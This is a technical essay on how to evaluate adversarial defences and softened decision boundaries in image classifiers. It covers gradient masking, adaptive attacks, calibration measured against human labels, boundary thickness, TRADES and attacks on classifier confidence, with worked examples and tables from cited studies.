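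Searches without gradients can expose gradient masking that PGD misses. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) re-tested an earlier defence for handwritten digits with Square Attack, which proposes random changes and keeps those that help. Accuracy fell from 28.75% to 13.0%. A single run of a gradient-free search can also miss adversarial examples. Mosbach and colleagues tested logit squeezing with an attack that estimates gradients from the outputs. With one start, the attack reduced accuracy only to 54.1%, although the true figure was 5.0% or lower. If a gradient-free search flips a prediction that the main search could not, the main search missed an adversarial example, but failing to find a flip is only weak evidence that none exists.

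Bisection is more dependable for generated pictures because it works even when the gradients are uninformative. The evaluator picks two latent codes whose pictures get different labels and bisects between them to find the boundary. The evaluator then moves outwards along the same line until the two pictures are as far apart as the limit allows. The line won't usually cross the boundary at its steepest point, so a successful gradient search should find pairs with a higher KL than the bisected pairs. If the bisected pairs have the higher KL, the gradient search has failed.

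These checks are a minimum, because a defence can defeat standard attacks in ways that no general list covers. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences, almost all of which their developers had already tested against some adaptive attack. The new attacks reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below what had been claimed. They were simpler than the earlier attacks, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and the researchers concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

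Their advice includes attacking the whole system, preprocessing included. For the CelebA defence, that would mean searching for pairs that still flip after the projection step, using an approximate gradient like the one used on Defense-GAN. They also warn that adversarial training against a weak attack doesn't protect against stronger ones, which is another reason to test the CelebA classifier with a search not used in its training. This advice dates from 2020, so an evaluator should add any later attack that has broken a similar defence.

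Finally, the results should include a classifier that gives every picture probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Its pair KL is zero, its confidence is as low as possible and, with a fixed rule for ties, it never flips. It therefore gets the best possible score on every measure of softness, even though it can't tell the classes apart. A defended classifier that had learned to recognise the generator's artefacts could behave like this only on generated pictures and still be accurate on photographs.

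Accuracy on generated versions of labelled photographs would show whether the classifier can still tell the generator's faces apart. In the CelebA experiment, this accuracy rose after retraining, so the defended classifier clearly could. Its confidence on those faces would be just as useful. If confidence was close to 0.5 even on correctly labelled faces that looked nothing like borderline cases, the softening went well beyond the boundary.

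## Checking the new uncertainty against human judgement

A softened classifier may pass every check for rescaling and gradient masking and still give intermediate probabilities to the wrong pictures. Suppose a defence lowers the probability of "female" on a generated face from 0.95 to 0.55. That is an improvement only if the face is ambiguous to people, which the classifier's own outputs can't show. Researchers usually ask many people to classify the face and treat the share who answer "female" as the target probability.

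### What the outputs on a close pair should be

In 2017, Jalal and colleagues defined a pair of pictures as adversarial if a reasonable person would disagree with the change in the classifier's confidence between them. They judged that the CelebA pairs they printed met this definition, but they report no survey in which people labelled the faces.

The definition covers only the change in the classifier's probability between the two pictures. If both get the same probability, the pair isn't adversarial, whether that probability is 0.95 or 0.55. But a reasonable person would object to 0.55 for a face that is obviously a woman's. The table shows what the outputs should be for three possible sets of human answers.

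| Share of people who answer "female" | Correct probabilities of "female" | Pair KL of the correct outputs (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on both pictures | 0.95, 0.95 | 0 |
| 50% on both pictures | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% on one picture, 40% on the other | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.36 |

A pair KL of zero therefore can't distinguish justified confidence from justified doubt, and sometimes it is wrong. Cases like the last row could occur among the CelebA pairs, because the two pictures often differed in small but meaningful ways, such as facial hair or wider eyes.

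*Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in terms of an oracle, an imaginary classifier that is always right. Adversarial training gives each altered image the label of the original, and that label is wrong if the alteration moves the image across the oracle's boundary. Huang and colleagues added a second network that weakens an alteration, pixel by pixel, where it risks making the original label wrong. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on unaltered images from 83.0% to 84.1%, and accuracy under 100-step PGD from 51.9% to 54.9%. The gain fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the second network learned from the classifier's own loss and not from people's labels. The CelebA penalty has no such correction, so it pulls the two outputs together on every pair, including any pair on which people would change their answer.

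### Human KL

Human KL measures how far a classifier's output is from people's answers. It is the KL divergence from the shares of people who choose each class to the classifier's probabilities.

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) use it in this direction, with the human answers first, as their main measure of whether a model's uncertainty matches people's.

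Suppose 95% of people label a face "female" and 5% label it "male", while a softened classifier gives 0.60 and 0.40. The human KL is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40), which is 0.437 − 0.104, or 0.33 nats. An output of 0.99 and 0.01 would have a human KL of only 0.04. On this face, the overconfident output is much closer to human judgement than the softened one, so the softening is an error.

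The comparison can mislead when the pair is close. In the next table, 95% of people answer "female" for both pictures. The hard and softened classifiers come from the temperature example and have pair KLs of 2.42 and 0.08, respectively.

| Classifier | Probability of "female" on the pair | Human KL, picture 1 | Human KL, picture 2 | Mean human KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.001 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
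| Softened | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Always 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Matches people | 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Softening cuts the mean human KL by more than half, but a classifier that gives every picture 0.50 does slightly better. All of the improvement comes from the second picture, where the hard classifier was confidently wrong. Softening increased the error on the first picture, which the hard classifier had almost exactly right. An evaluator should therefore report the human KL of a constant 0.50 next to the results for both classifiers. A defence that can't beat this baseline has not learned how ambiguous the pictures are.

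Lowering the confidence of a correct prediction from 0.94 to 0.60 reduces the human KL only if fewer than about 81% of people agree with the label. If people split evenly, the same change reduces the human KL from 0.74 to 0.02.

### Why calibration error says little about the boundary

Studies of calibration more often report the expected calibration error (ECE), which needs only one label per image. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy:

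ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k and N is the total.

Because the ECE weights each bin's gap by nₖ / N, it can hide a large gap in a small bin. Suppose a test set has 10,000 photographs. On 9,900 of them, a classifier has a confidence of 0.97 and labels 97% correctly. The other 100 lie near its boundary, where a defence has lowered its confidence to 0.60 even though the classifier labels 95 of them correctly. The gap on these 100 photographs is 35 percentage points, but they make up only 1% of the set, so the ECE is 0.35%, which most readers would call excellent calibration.

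Errors can also cancel within a bin. If a bin with a mean confidence of 0.7 contains 50 ordinary photographs, 90% of them classified correctly, and 50 borderline ones, 50% of them classified correctly, its overall accuracy is 70% and it adds nothing to the ECE.

Computing the ECE on close pairs alone removes the dilution but creates a new bias. Accuracy on flipped pairs whose pictures both show the same class is always 50%, so a defence gets its lowest ECE on them when its confidence is 0.50, even if everyone recognises the faces. Human KL avoids this because it reaches zero only when the output matches people's answers on each picture.

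Another reason Pavlovic and colleagues reject ECE is that it uses only the top probability. A ten-class classifier that gives an image 0.6 "cat" and 0.4 "dog" gets the same ECE as one that gives it 0.6 "cat" and 0.4 "truck", even if the people who didn't answer "cat" all answered "dog".

### What a majority label leaves out

Most datasets record a single label for each image, even where people disagreed. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) measured this disagreement for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They recruited 2,571 people online, who each sorted 200 images into the ten classes with no time limit. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. CIFAR-10 suited the study because its images are only 32 pixels wide and many lie close to the border between two categories.

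Replacing the distribution of human answers with the majority label changes which classifier looks calibrated. Suppose 70% of people call each of 100 images a cat, and a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. Its prediction matches the majority label every time, so it appears underconfident by 30 points. But it matches the answer of a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated to human judgement. Using majority labels would therefore make a correctly softened boundary look like a fault.

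Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* how this misleads temperature scaling, the correction for overall confidence described earlier. They generated three clusters of points on a plane. In the middle cluster, 70% of the labels belonged to one class and 30% to another, and a majority vote assigned every point to the first class. They trained a small network and fitted its temperature on the majority labels. They then measured the ECE against the majority labels and against labels drawn at random from the true proportions, averaging the latter over 100 draws.

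| | ECE, majority labels | ECE, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before fitting a temperature | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| After fitting a temperature | 1.11% | 9.64% |

The fitted temperature was 0.62, which raised the network's confidence. With majority labels, the loss on the middle cluster keeps falling as the probability of the winning class approaches 1, although the correct probability is 0.70. The correction made the network worse on the ambiguous points, even though the usual measure improved.

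The bias also appears with real images. Tao and colleagues fitted temperatures for a 97.3%-accurate ResNet-50 on half of CIFAR-10H and tested them on the other half, measuring ECE against people's answers. Fitting to majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and an ECE of 4.29%. Fitting to the full distributions of answers gave a temperature of 3.18 and an ECE of 1.51%. People disagreed much more often on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence in a pair implied the other. The corresponding errors there were 10.55% and 3.22% for one model. The error left by the majority-label temperature grew with human disagreement in all three combinations of dataset and model they plotted.

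An evaluator who fits temperatures before comparing two classifiers should therefore fit them to individual answers. One answer per image may be enough. Tao and colleagues got an ECE of 1.53% on CIFAR-10H with one randomly chosen answer per image, practically the same as with all 51.

A classifier can have a low ECE against human answers and still be uncertain about the wrong images. The better temperature cut the ResNet-50's ECE by almost two-thirds, but the average squared distance between its outputs and people's answers only fell from 0.112 to 0.110. Another correction, which adjusts confidence with a rising step function, had the lowest ECE, 0.72%, but a larger squared distance, 0.115. Both corrections mostly adjust the overall amount of uncertainty, so the classifier's outputs have to be compared with people's answers image by image.

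### Training on people's answers

The work on CIFAR-10H also suggests what well-placed uncertainty looks like. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on the human distributions and compared them with the same networks trained on single labels. They scored both versions by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability of the label), where lower is better. Averaged over the networks, training on the human distributions improved both measures, accuracy and cross-entropy, and improved cross-entropy more.

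| Test images | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, human labels | Cross-entropy, single labels | Cross-entropy, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 images | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet images of related but different things, such as zebras for "horse" | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The networks trained on human labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Raising the temperature lowers confidence on right and wrong answers alike, so this pattern is useful to look for in a softened classifier.

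Soft labels of any kind would lower confidence somewhat, so Peterson and colleagues compared several kinds. They measured cross-entropy against people's answers, which equals the human KL plus a term that depends only on the people, so two networks tested on the same images differ in cross-entropy by exactly their difference in human KL. A VGG network with further training on single labels scored 0.54. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, lowered this to 0.47, and human distributions lowered it to 0.34. Against the ordinary labels, the single-label network scored 0.20 and the human-distribution network scored 0.21, so an evaluator who used only that measure would have missed the improvement.

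Peterson and colleagues also report that training on human labels made the networks significantly more resistant to adversarial attacks. This resistance needs to be tested as carefully as any other defence, because networks trained with heavy label smoothing also appeared to resist PGD until attacks with many restarts reduced their accuracy to almost zero.

Some of the benefit of collecting new labels comes from correcting old mistakes. Pavlovic and colleagues separated this from the benefit of using label distributions by training one set of networks to recognize handwritten digits with the new majority labels and another with the new distributions, which have the same top class. On digits that people disagreed about, a small convolutional network averaged 69.8% accuracy with majority labels and 74.7% with distributions. Accuracy varied between training runs by about 2 points, so the 5-point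 gap probably reflects the distributions themselves. They conclude that the larger benefit is better calibration on difficult digits.

### Comparing people and networks near the boundary

Classifiers that are equally accurate on ordinary images can behave differently on ambiguous ones. Vlaar (2021), in *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary*, tested volunteers and several networks on a series of GAN images that gradually turn one handwritten digit into another. Networks with equal accuracy on the standard test set behaved differently on these images. The CelebA classifiers were both 97% accurate, so they could also differ on ambiguous images.

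Vlaar also trained networks several times and found that, on images that people had difficulty with, the predictions of more accurate networks varied less from run to run. This may not be desirable, because when people disagree about a digit, giving it the same label in every run hides the disagreement unless the predicted probabilities reflect it. Vlaar leaves open how a network should behave on an image that could belong to either class.

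Wei and colleagues ran a much larger comparison using digits they had generated near network boundaries. They collected 500 answers from each of 400 people. After excluding 154 participants based on check questions, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images, a dataset they call variMNIST. They compared the entropy of people's answers, a measure of how spread out the answers are, with the entropy of each network's output. For an ordinary VGG network, the rank correlation was 0.08, so its uncertainty barely predicted which digits people would disagree on. After further training on people's answers, the correlation was 0.74.

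The low starting figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because the images all came from near some network's boundary, which limits how much the networks' uncertainty could vary. Even so, it is a reason for caution about claims of softening, because a classifier can become less confident on borderline images as a group without being more uncertain about the ones people find more ambiguous. The correlation measures that image-by-image agreement.

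The generator can't replace human judgement either. Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to relabel digits that another team had made by mixing the latent codes of two different digits and had labelled with a classifier. The majority human label differed from the original label for about 33% of these images, compared with about 3% of ordinary handwritten digits. A face generated halfway between a man's latent code and a woman's might look entirely female, so an evaluator shouldn't assume the correct output is 0.50.

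### The limits of human labels

A small group of annotators can misrepresent how much people disagree about an image. If one person in five would dissent from a label, six annotators will still all agree on it 26% of the time. With two classes and n annotators, even a classifier that matched the whole population exactly would have an average human KL of roughly 1/(2n), because the annotators are only a sample. That is 0.08 nats for six people and 0.01 for 51. variMNIST and the dataset of Pavlovic and colleagues both have just under six answers per image, so small differences in human KL on a single image mean little in either.

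Averaging over many pictures can reduce the number of human answers needed for each one. When two classifiers receive the same frozen pictures, the term for disagreement among people cancels, so one answer per picture is enough to estimate the difference in mean human KL. Fresh pairs use different pictures for each classifier, so the term doesn't cancel and each picture needs many answers.

Careless answers look like ambiguity. If six people each click the wrong button 5% of the time, 26% of clear images will show some disagreement. Wei and colleagues counted an image as successfully dividing people if at least 80% of answers went to its two target digits and at least 10% went to each. With six answers, an image can meet this standard when only one person chooses the second digit, possibly by mistake.

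Check questions with obvious answers catch the least reliable participants, but the studies differ greatly in the share of people they removed. Peterson and colleagues excluded 14 participants for scoring below 75% on them, about 0.5% of the total, whereas Wei and colleagues excluded 39%. Mixing unambiguous pictures into the survey is a better approach because it shows how often people answer wrongly even when the picture is clear. If 3% of those answers are wrong, a split of 97% to 3% on a borderline face is no evidence of doubt.

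The result also depends on how long people see each image and what answers they can give. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the boundary method to facial expressions, such as a face between anger and fear. They kept 66 of 100 participants, who gave 22,450 answers on 1,678 images, and nearly all the images produced some disagreement. But each face appeared for only 200 milliseconds, and people with more time might have agreed more often. Pavlovic and colleagues asked about every digit separately, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as the choices, partly because people are poor at stating their own uncertainty as a number. This means deciding how much an "unsure" should count, and they report results with it counting as much as a "yes" and half as much.

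People's answers can split evenly because everyone is guessing or because two groups see the image differently and are both sure. Some of the disagreement in these studies reflects consistent differences between people. Wei and colleagues trained a separate network on each participant's answers. These networks predicted their participants' choices about 5 percentage points more accurately on average than a network trained on the whole group, with improvements for 241 of the 246 participants. Deng and colleagues found an average gain of 3 percentage points for faces. The right probability for a borderline image therefore depends on whom the evaluator recruits, and a classifier that matches one population may be miscalibrated for another.

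A large majority of people could agree about a CelebA photograph and still be wrong, because it shows a real person. A generated face depicts nobody, so people's perception is the only standard for judging it.

### A survey for the CelebA pairs

Jalal and colleagues' claim of "natural uncertainty" would be cheap to test. One possible design is as follows:

1. Draw 100 frozen pairs at random and mix their 200 pictures with photographs that are easy to label.
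2. Show each picture on its own to 20 people, never giving both pictures of a pair to the same person, who might otherwise make the answers match.
3. Ask whether the face looks male or female, with a separate option for pictures that don't look like a face, and keep every individual answer.
4. Use ten of the answers to sort the pictures into clear and disputed ones, and the other ten to compute the human KL of both classifiers and of a constant 0.50. Using the same answers for both steps would make chance disagreement look like ambiguity.

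The generated faces need 4,000 judgements. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for 200, so the judgements would cost about $30 at that rate. Judgements of the easy photographs and any platform fees would be extra. If the defence made the classifier appropriately uncertain, its human KL should fall on the disputed faces without rising on the clear ones that the undefended classifier already labelled correctly. If human KL fell only on faces that the undefended classifier got wrong, that would only show that the defended classifier is less confident in its mistakes.

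## Measuring the width of the boundary

After a defence, the region of low confidence around a softened boundary may be narrow, or wide enough to include faces whose labels nobody would dispute. Comparing close pairs doesn't distinguish these cases, because each pair samples the output at only two nearby points. On the fresh CelebA pairs that flipped, the average confidence was at most 0.71, but this doesn't show how far the low confidence extends. Confidence might rise to 0.99 slightly farther out, or it might still be 0.75 on an ordinary photograph.

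### Boundary thickness

To find where the doubt stops, an evaluator can follow the output along a longer line and measure the stretch on which it is middling. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, call the average length of this stretch the boundary thickness. Take two images, x and x′, to which the classifier gives labels i and j. Let g be the probability of class i minus the probability of class j, so that g is zero where the two classes tie, and choose a lower level α and an upper level β. Then

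thickness = average of [ ‖x − x′‖ × share of the segment from x to x′ on which α < g < β ].

Yang and colleagues computed it as follows:

1. Pick a training image at random and note its predicted class.
2. Use PGD to push the image towards another class, also picked at random. In their tests of ordinary networks, the attack took 20 steps of 0.2 and could move the image a total distance of 1.0.
3. Run the classifier on 128 evenly spaced points along the straight segment from the image to its altered version.
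4. Add up the lengths of the parts where g lies between the two levels, which they set at 0 and 0.75.
5. Repeat for 320 images and take the average.

Thicknesses from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same levels and colour scale. With two classes, levels of 0 and 0.75 cover probabilities from 0.5 to 0.875, which are all on one side of the boundary. Yang and colleagues expect levels of −0.75 and 0.75 to give twice the thickness. They also rescaled the colour values, which made all their distances about five times larger.

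### The width in a simple case

Yang and colleagues prove that the boundary thickness of a two-class linear classifier is the difference between the logits at the two levels, divided by the length of the weight vector. This holds if the segment is perpendicular to the boundary and long enough to reach both levels.

In the one-input classifier sigmoid(kx), the length of the weight vector is k. The logit difference is −ln 3 at a probability of 0.25 and ln 3 at 0.75, so the distance in x between these two points is 2 ln 3 / k, or about 2.2/k. The table gives this width for the four classifiers from the first example, next to the KL of the pair at x = −0.1 and x = +0.1.

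| Probability of class B | Pair KL (nats) | Width from 0.25 to 0.75 | Distance from x = 1 to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid(20x) | 1.52 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| sigmoid(2x) | 0.02 | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| sigmoid(20(x − 0.2)) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| sigmoid(2x + 18x³) | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.0 |

Unlike the pair KL, the width stays the same when the boundary moves to x = 0.2, which correctly shows that nothing has softened. The width also distinguishes sigmoid(2x) from the cubic variant, which has the same pair KL but a much narrower region of uncertainty.

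A temperature of 10 makes the boundary ten times wider so, as with the pair KL, an evaluator should fit a temperature to each classifier before comparing widths.

### Choosing the segments

If a segment is too short, the measured width is too small. Between x = −0.1 and x = +0.1, the output of sigmoid(2x) stays between 0.25 and 0.75, so the measured width is 0.2, the length of the segment, instead of 1.1. Yang and colleagues also found that thickness shrank when the attack could not move inputs far enough. The remedy is to lengthen each segment until the output crosses both levels or, if that is impossible, to record the width as "at least" the measured value. If the attack fails to change the label, classes i and j are the same and g is zero everywhere, so those segments need to be counted separately.

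Segments between two random images of different classes can be found without an adversarial attack, but they usually cross the boundary at a slant, which inflates the measured width. For a flat boundary, a segment at 60 degrees to the perpendicular doubles it. When Yang and colleagues tried random pairs, every measured thickness was much larger, but the ranking of their training methods stayed the same.

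Total length also doesn't distinguish one wide crossing from several narrow ones. Suppose the probability of a class rises steadily from 0 to 1 along a segment. It is between 0.25 and 0.75 for half the length. If it instead rises, falls and rises again between 0 and 1, taking a third of the segment each time, the total is still half the length, but it is split among three crossings, each a third as wide. Yang and colleagues prefer segments that end at an adversarial example partly because an attack tends to stop at the nearest crossing. Counting the crossings on each segment is another simple check.

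For the CelebA faces, a straight line between two pictures would pass through pictures the generator cannot produce. An evaluator could instead take the latent codes of a flipped pair and extend the line through them in both directions until the probability of "male" passes 0.25 on one side and 0.75 on the other. The width is then the sum of the distances between successive pictures along that path.

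Most of these methods still depend on an attack, as *RDI* (2025) points out, so gradient masking can distort them. In *ROBY*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) avoid attacks by measuring how tightly each class's images cluster in a network's features and how far apart the clusters are. They report that this measure tracks attack success rates at about 1% of the computing time. However, they deliberately don't calculate distances to the boundary, so their metric can't show its width.

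### Thickness and robustness

Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with weight decay, and with mixup. The boundary was thinnest without weight decay and thickest with mixup. Accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, rose in the same order. But they measured thickness on the softmax outputs, and weight decay and mixup may lower confidence on every image, so some of the extra thickness could be an effect of scale.

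They then designed noisy mixup, which also blends photographs with images of pure noise and gives the noise its own class. Noisy mixup made the boundary thicker than mixup did. As a control, they trained networks that had the noise class but never blended noise with photographs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with PGD attack strength measured on the 0–255 colour scale.

| Training | Unaltered images | Corrupted images | PGD, strength 4 | PGD, strength 8 |
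|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Mixup with a separate noise class | 95.3% | 82.1% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 25.7% | 11.7% |

Most of the gain on corrupted images came from adding the class, and most of the gain under PGD came from the blending. Even so, 11.7% is poor protection, since adversarially trained networks still classify about half their images correctly at that attack strength.

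Yang and colleagues also adversarially trained one type of network under 16 settings, varying the learning rate and the amount of regularisation. Networks with thicker boundaries were more accurate under attack, and that accuracy fell less between training and test images. The average distance to the boundary, measured along the attack, did not separate the better networks from the worse ones. Thickness roughly equals this distance when its upper level is 1 instead of 0.75, and the link between thickness and robustness broke down abruptly as the level approached 1.

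A much larger test gave weaker results. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight factors, including network design, training method and amount of data. They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare each measure with the robust generalisation gap, which is the difference between accuracy under attack on training images and on test images. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

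Across all the networks, thickness had almost no correlation with the gap (−0.02). The correlation was strong only under narrower conditions, such as when every network had standard adversarial training. A small gap also doesn't mean that a network is robust, since a network that fails on every attacked image has a gap of zero. The correlation between thickness and accuracy under attack on test images was 0.32.

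The evidence therefore supports using thickness to describe the boundary, and perhaps to compare networks with similar training. But when a defence has changed the training method, as it usually has in a before-and-after test, the evidence doesn't justify inferring robustness from thickness.

### Boundary error and TRADES

An attacker cares about how many images lie within reach of the boundary, whatever its width. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate this number from ordinary mistakes:

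robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without alteration. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the boundary for an allowed alteration to change the predicted label. The robust error is the share that an attacker can get misclassified, including images that need no alteration.

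Reducing natural error can increase boundary error, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the two classes alternate in stripes as wide as the largest perturbation the attacker can make. The classifier that labels every point correctly has a natural error of 0% and a boundary error of 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label has no boundary, so its boundary error is 0%, but its natural error is 50%.

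Counting errors gives no gradient to train on, so TRADES, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, minimises a smooth substitute:

loss on the image + (1/λ) × largest divergence between the outputs on the image and on any allowed alteration of it.

The first term lowers the natural error, and the second pushes the boundary away from the training images. The divergence is usually KL, and at every training step PGD searches for the alteration that makes it largest. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence and its gradient are zero at the original.

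The penalty resembles the one in the CelebA defence, except that one picture in each pair is always a training photograph. The table shows how the penalty's weight, 1/λ, affects a CIFAR-10 network. The table's boundary errors are robust error under 20-step PGD minus natural error, so a stronger attack could raise them.

| Weight on the penalty | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
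| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 5 lowered the boundary error by 11 points and raised the natural error by 5. Robust accuracy alone would show only the net gain of 6 points.

Neither the boundary error nor the penalty measures softness. The classifiers sigmoid(20x) and sigmoid(2x) both have their boundary at x = 0. If an attacker can move a training image at x = 1 by 0.5, the image can't cross the boundary, so neither classifier has any boundary error there. The penalty, which is the KL between the outputs at x = 1 and x = 0.5, is 0.00005 nats for the steep classifier and 0.07 for the soft one, so it is lower for the steep one. If the attacker can move the image by 1.1, just past the boundary, the penalty is 2.13 for the steep classifier and 0.41 for the soft one. Training with such a penalty may therefore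 soften the boundary only where the attacker can reach it.

With many classes, the penalty may also respond to the wrong differences. *THAT* (2021) argues that the many classes with near-zero probability account for most of the KL term in TRADES. This isn't a concern with two classes, but it is a reason to check which classes contribute to a KL divergence measured on ImageNet.

### Margin and smoothness

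Two equally robust classifiers can have very different outputs around the same images. *Bridged adversarial training* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared the margin and smoothness of TRADES and standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The margin was the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. Smoothness was measured by the KL divergence from the output on an image to the output on its attacked copy, with a lower value meaning a smoother classifier.

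Standard adversarial training and TRADES had almost the same accuracy under 50-step PGD, at 53.94% and 52.98%. But TRADES gave smaller margins and a lower KL than standard adversarial training, which gave many images margins close to 1. An evaluator who looked only at the KL would have judged TRADES clearly better.

*Bridged adversarial training* proves that the KL penalty pushes the margin down. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on an image and 0.60 on the attacked copy. The KL is 0.33 nats. If the first probability falls to 0.75 and the second stays at 0.60, the KL drops to 0.05 nats. The margin on the image also falls, from 0.90 to 0.50, but the attacked copy is no safer. The proposed remedy adds up the KLs between successive points on the way from the image to its attacked copy, which weakens the pressure to lower the first probability.

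A low KL can even go with a successful attack, as in this example with two classes.

| Probability of the correct class | On the image | On the attacked copy | KL (nats) | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change, boundary within reach | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.007 | yes |
| Large change, boundary out of reach | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.38 | no |

The margin here is a difference between probabilities, so a higher temperature shrinks it without moving the boundary. Other researchers use "margin" for the distance from an image to the boundary, which temperature can't change.

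### Choosing a measure

The distance from an image to the boundary has to be found by searching among the images themselves. Paiton and colleagues used an attack to find the nearest crossings, then bisected along 100 random directions between them. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so the nearest crossing was not an isolated weak spot. Any distance found this way is an upper limit, because a better search might find a nearer crossing.

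| Question | Measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How far can an image move before its label changes? | Distance to the boundary | A weak attack makes it too large |
| How many correctly labelled images can an attacker reach? | Boundary error | A weak attack makes it too small |
| How far does the doubt extend? | Width between two fixed probabilities | Temperature, and segments that are short or slanted |
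| How much does the output change over a small distance? | Pair KL or total variation | Temperature, a boundary that has moved, and pairs at different distances |

The width and the change across fresh pairs are the relevant measures of whether a defence has softened the boundary, while the distance or the boundary error is needed to show that it has made the classifier harder to fool.

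## Testing confidence on inputs that are under attack

A soft boundary gives low confidence only to inputs near it, and an attacker can push an input past that region. PGD keeps altering an image as long as the loss rises, so it usually uses its whole perturbation budget. If the budget is large enough, the altered image passes through the uncertain region and the classifier confidently mislabels it.

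In the one-input example, suppose an image of class B lies at x = 1 and an attacker moves it towards class A. The last two columns give the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, A, when the attack ends at x = −0.1 or x = −0.5.

| Probability of class B | Confidence before the attack | Wrong-label confidence, budget 1.1 | Wrong-label confidence, budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid(20x) | above 0.999 | 0.88 | above 0.999 |
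| sigmoid(2x) | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| sigmoid(2x + 18x³) | above 0.999 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

A system that rejects every prediction with a confidence below 0.8 catches the mistakes of both soft classifiers at the smaller attack budget, but misses the cubic variant's mistakes at the larger one. An evaluator wants a classifier to soften only near the boundary on ordinary photographs, but this also leaves the attacker a narrower soft region to cross.

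### Attacks on confidence alone

An attacker may not need to change the label. Many systems pass low-confidence images to a person, and Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues describe two ways to exploit this in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*. An over-confidence attack raises the probability of the label the classifier already favours, so a doubtful image skips review. An under-confidence attack pushes the output towards equal probabilities, which overloads reviewers with images the classifier could have handled.

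Suppose a classifier gives a face a probability of 0.70 for "male", and the two attacks can move this to 0.90 or 0.55. The label stays "male", so a flip fraction doesn't measure the change. Ledda and colleagues measure the range with entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 nats when the classifier is certain to 0.69 nats when it gives both classes equal probability. The entropy is 0.33 nats at 0.90 and 0.69 nats at 0.55. The difference, 0.36 nats, is the uncertainty span of that face. The average span over many images measures how much an attacker can change the classifier's uncertainty.

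Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training narrows this span without any defence designed for the purpose. Their theory covers two classes and unlimited data. Let z be the true share of class A among images that look the same. Ordinary training then leads to an output of z. In adversarial training, the attacker lowers the probability of the labelled class by some amount β, whichever class that is. The average loss becomes

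−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β),

where α is the probability of A on the unaltered image. Setting the derivative to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the classifier's output is 0.74.

The adversarially trained classifier therefore never has lower entropy on unaltered images than the ordinary classifier, which is why it is harder to make overconfident. But the correct output in this example is 0.9, so some of the softness from adversarial training is underconfidence.

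Ledda and colleagues also tested robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In addition, they tested a robust model that labels each pixel of a photograph. They conclude that defending against adversarial examples also makes uncertainty estimates more secure in common attack scenarios.

A narrow span means that confidence is stable, but not necessarily informative. For example, a classifier that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every picture has a span of zero. An evaluator also needs to check whether the classifier is less confident when it is wrong.

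### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The test needs real photographs with known labels, because the question is whether each answer is correct:

1. Attack every test photograph within a stated budget, and keep the altered copy even if the classifier still labels it correctly.
2. Record the label and the confidence on each copy, and report the confidence on successful attacks separately.
3. Measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on the unaltered photographs and on the attacked copies.
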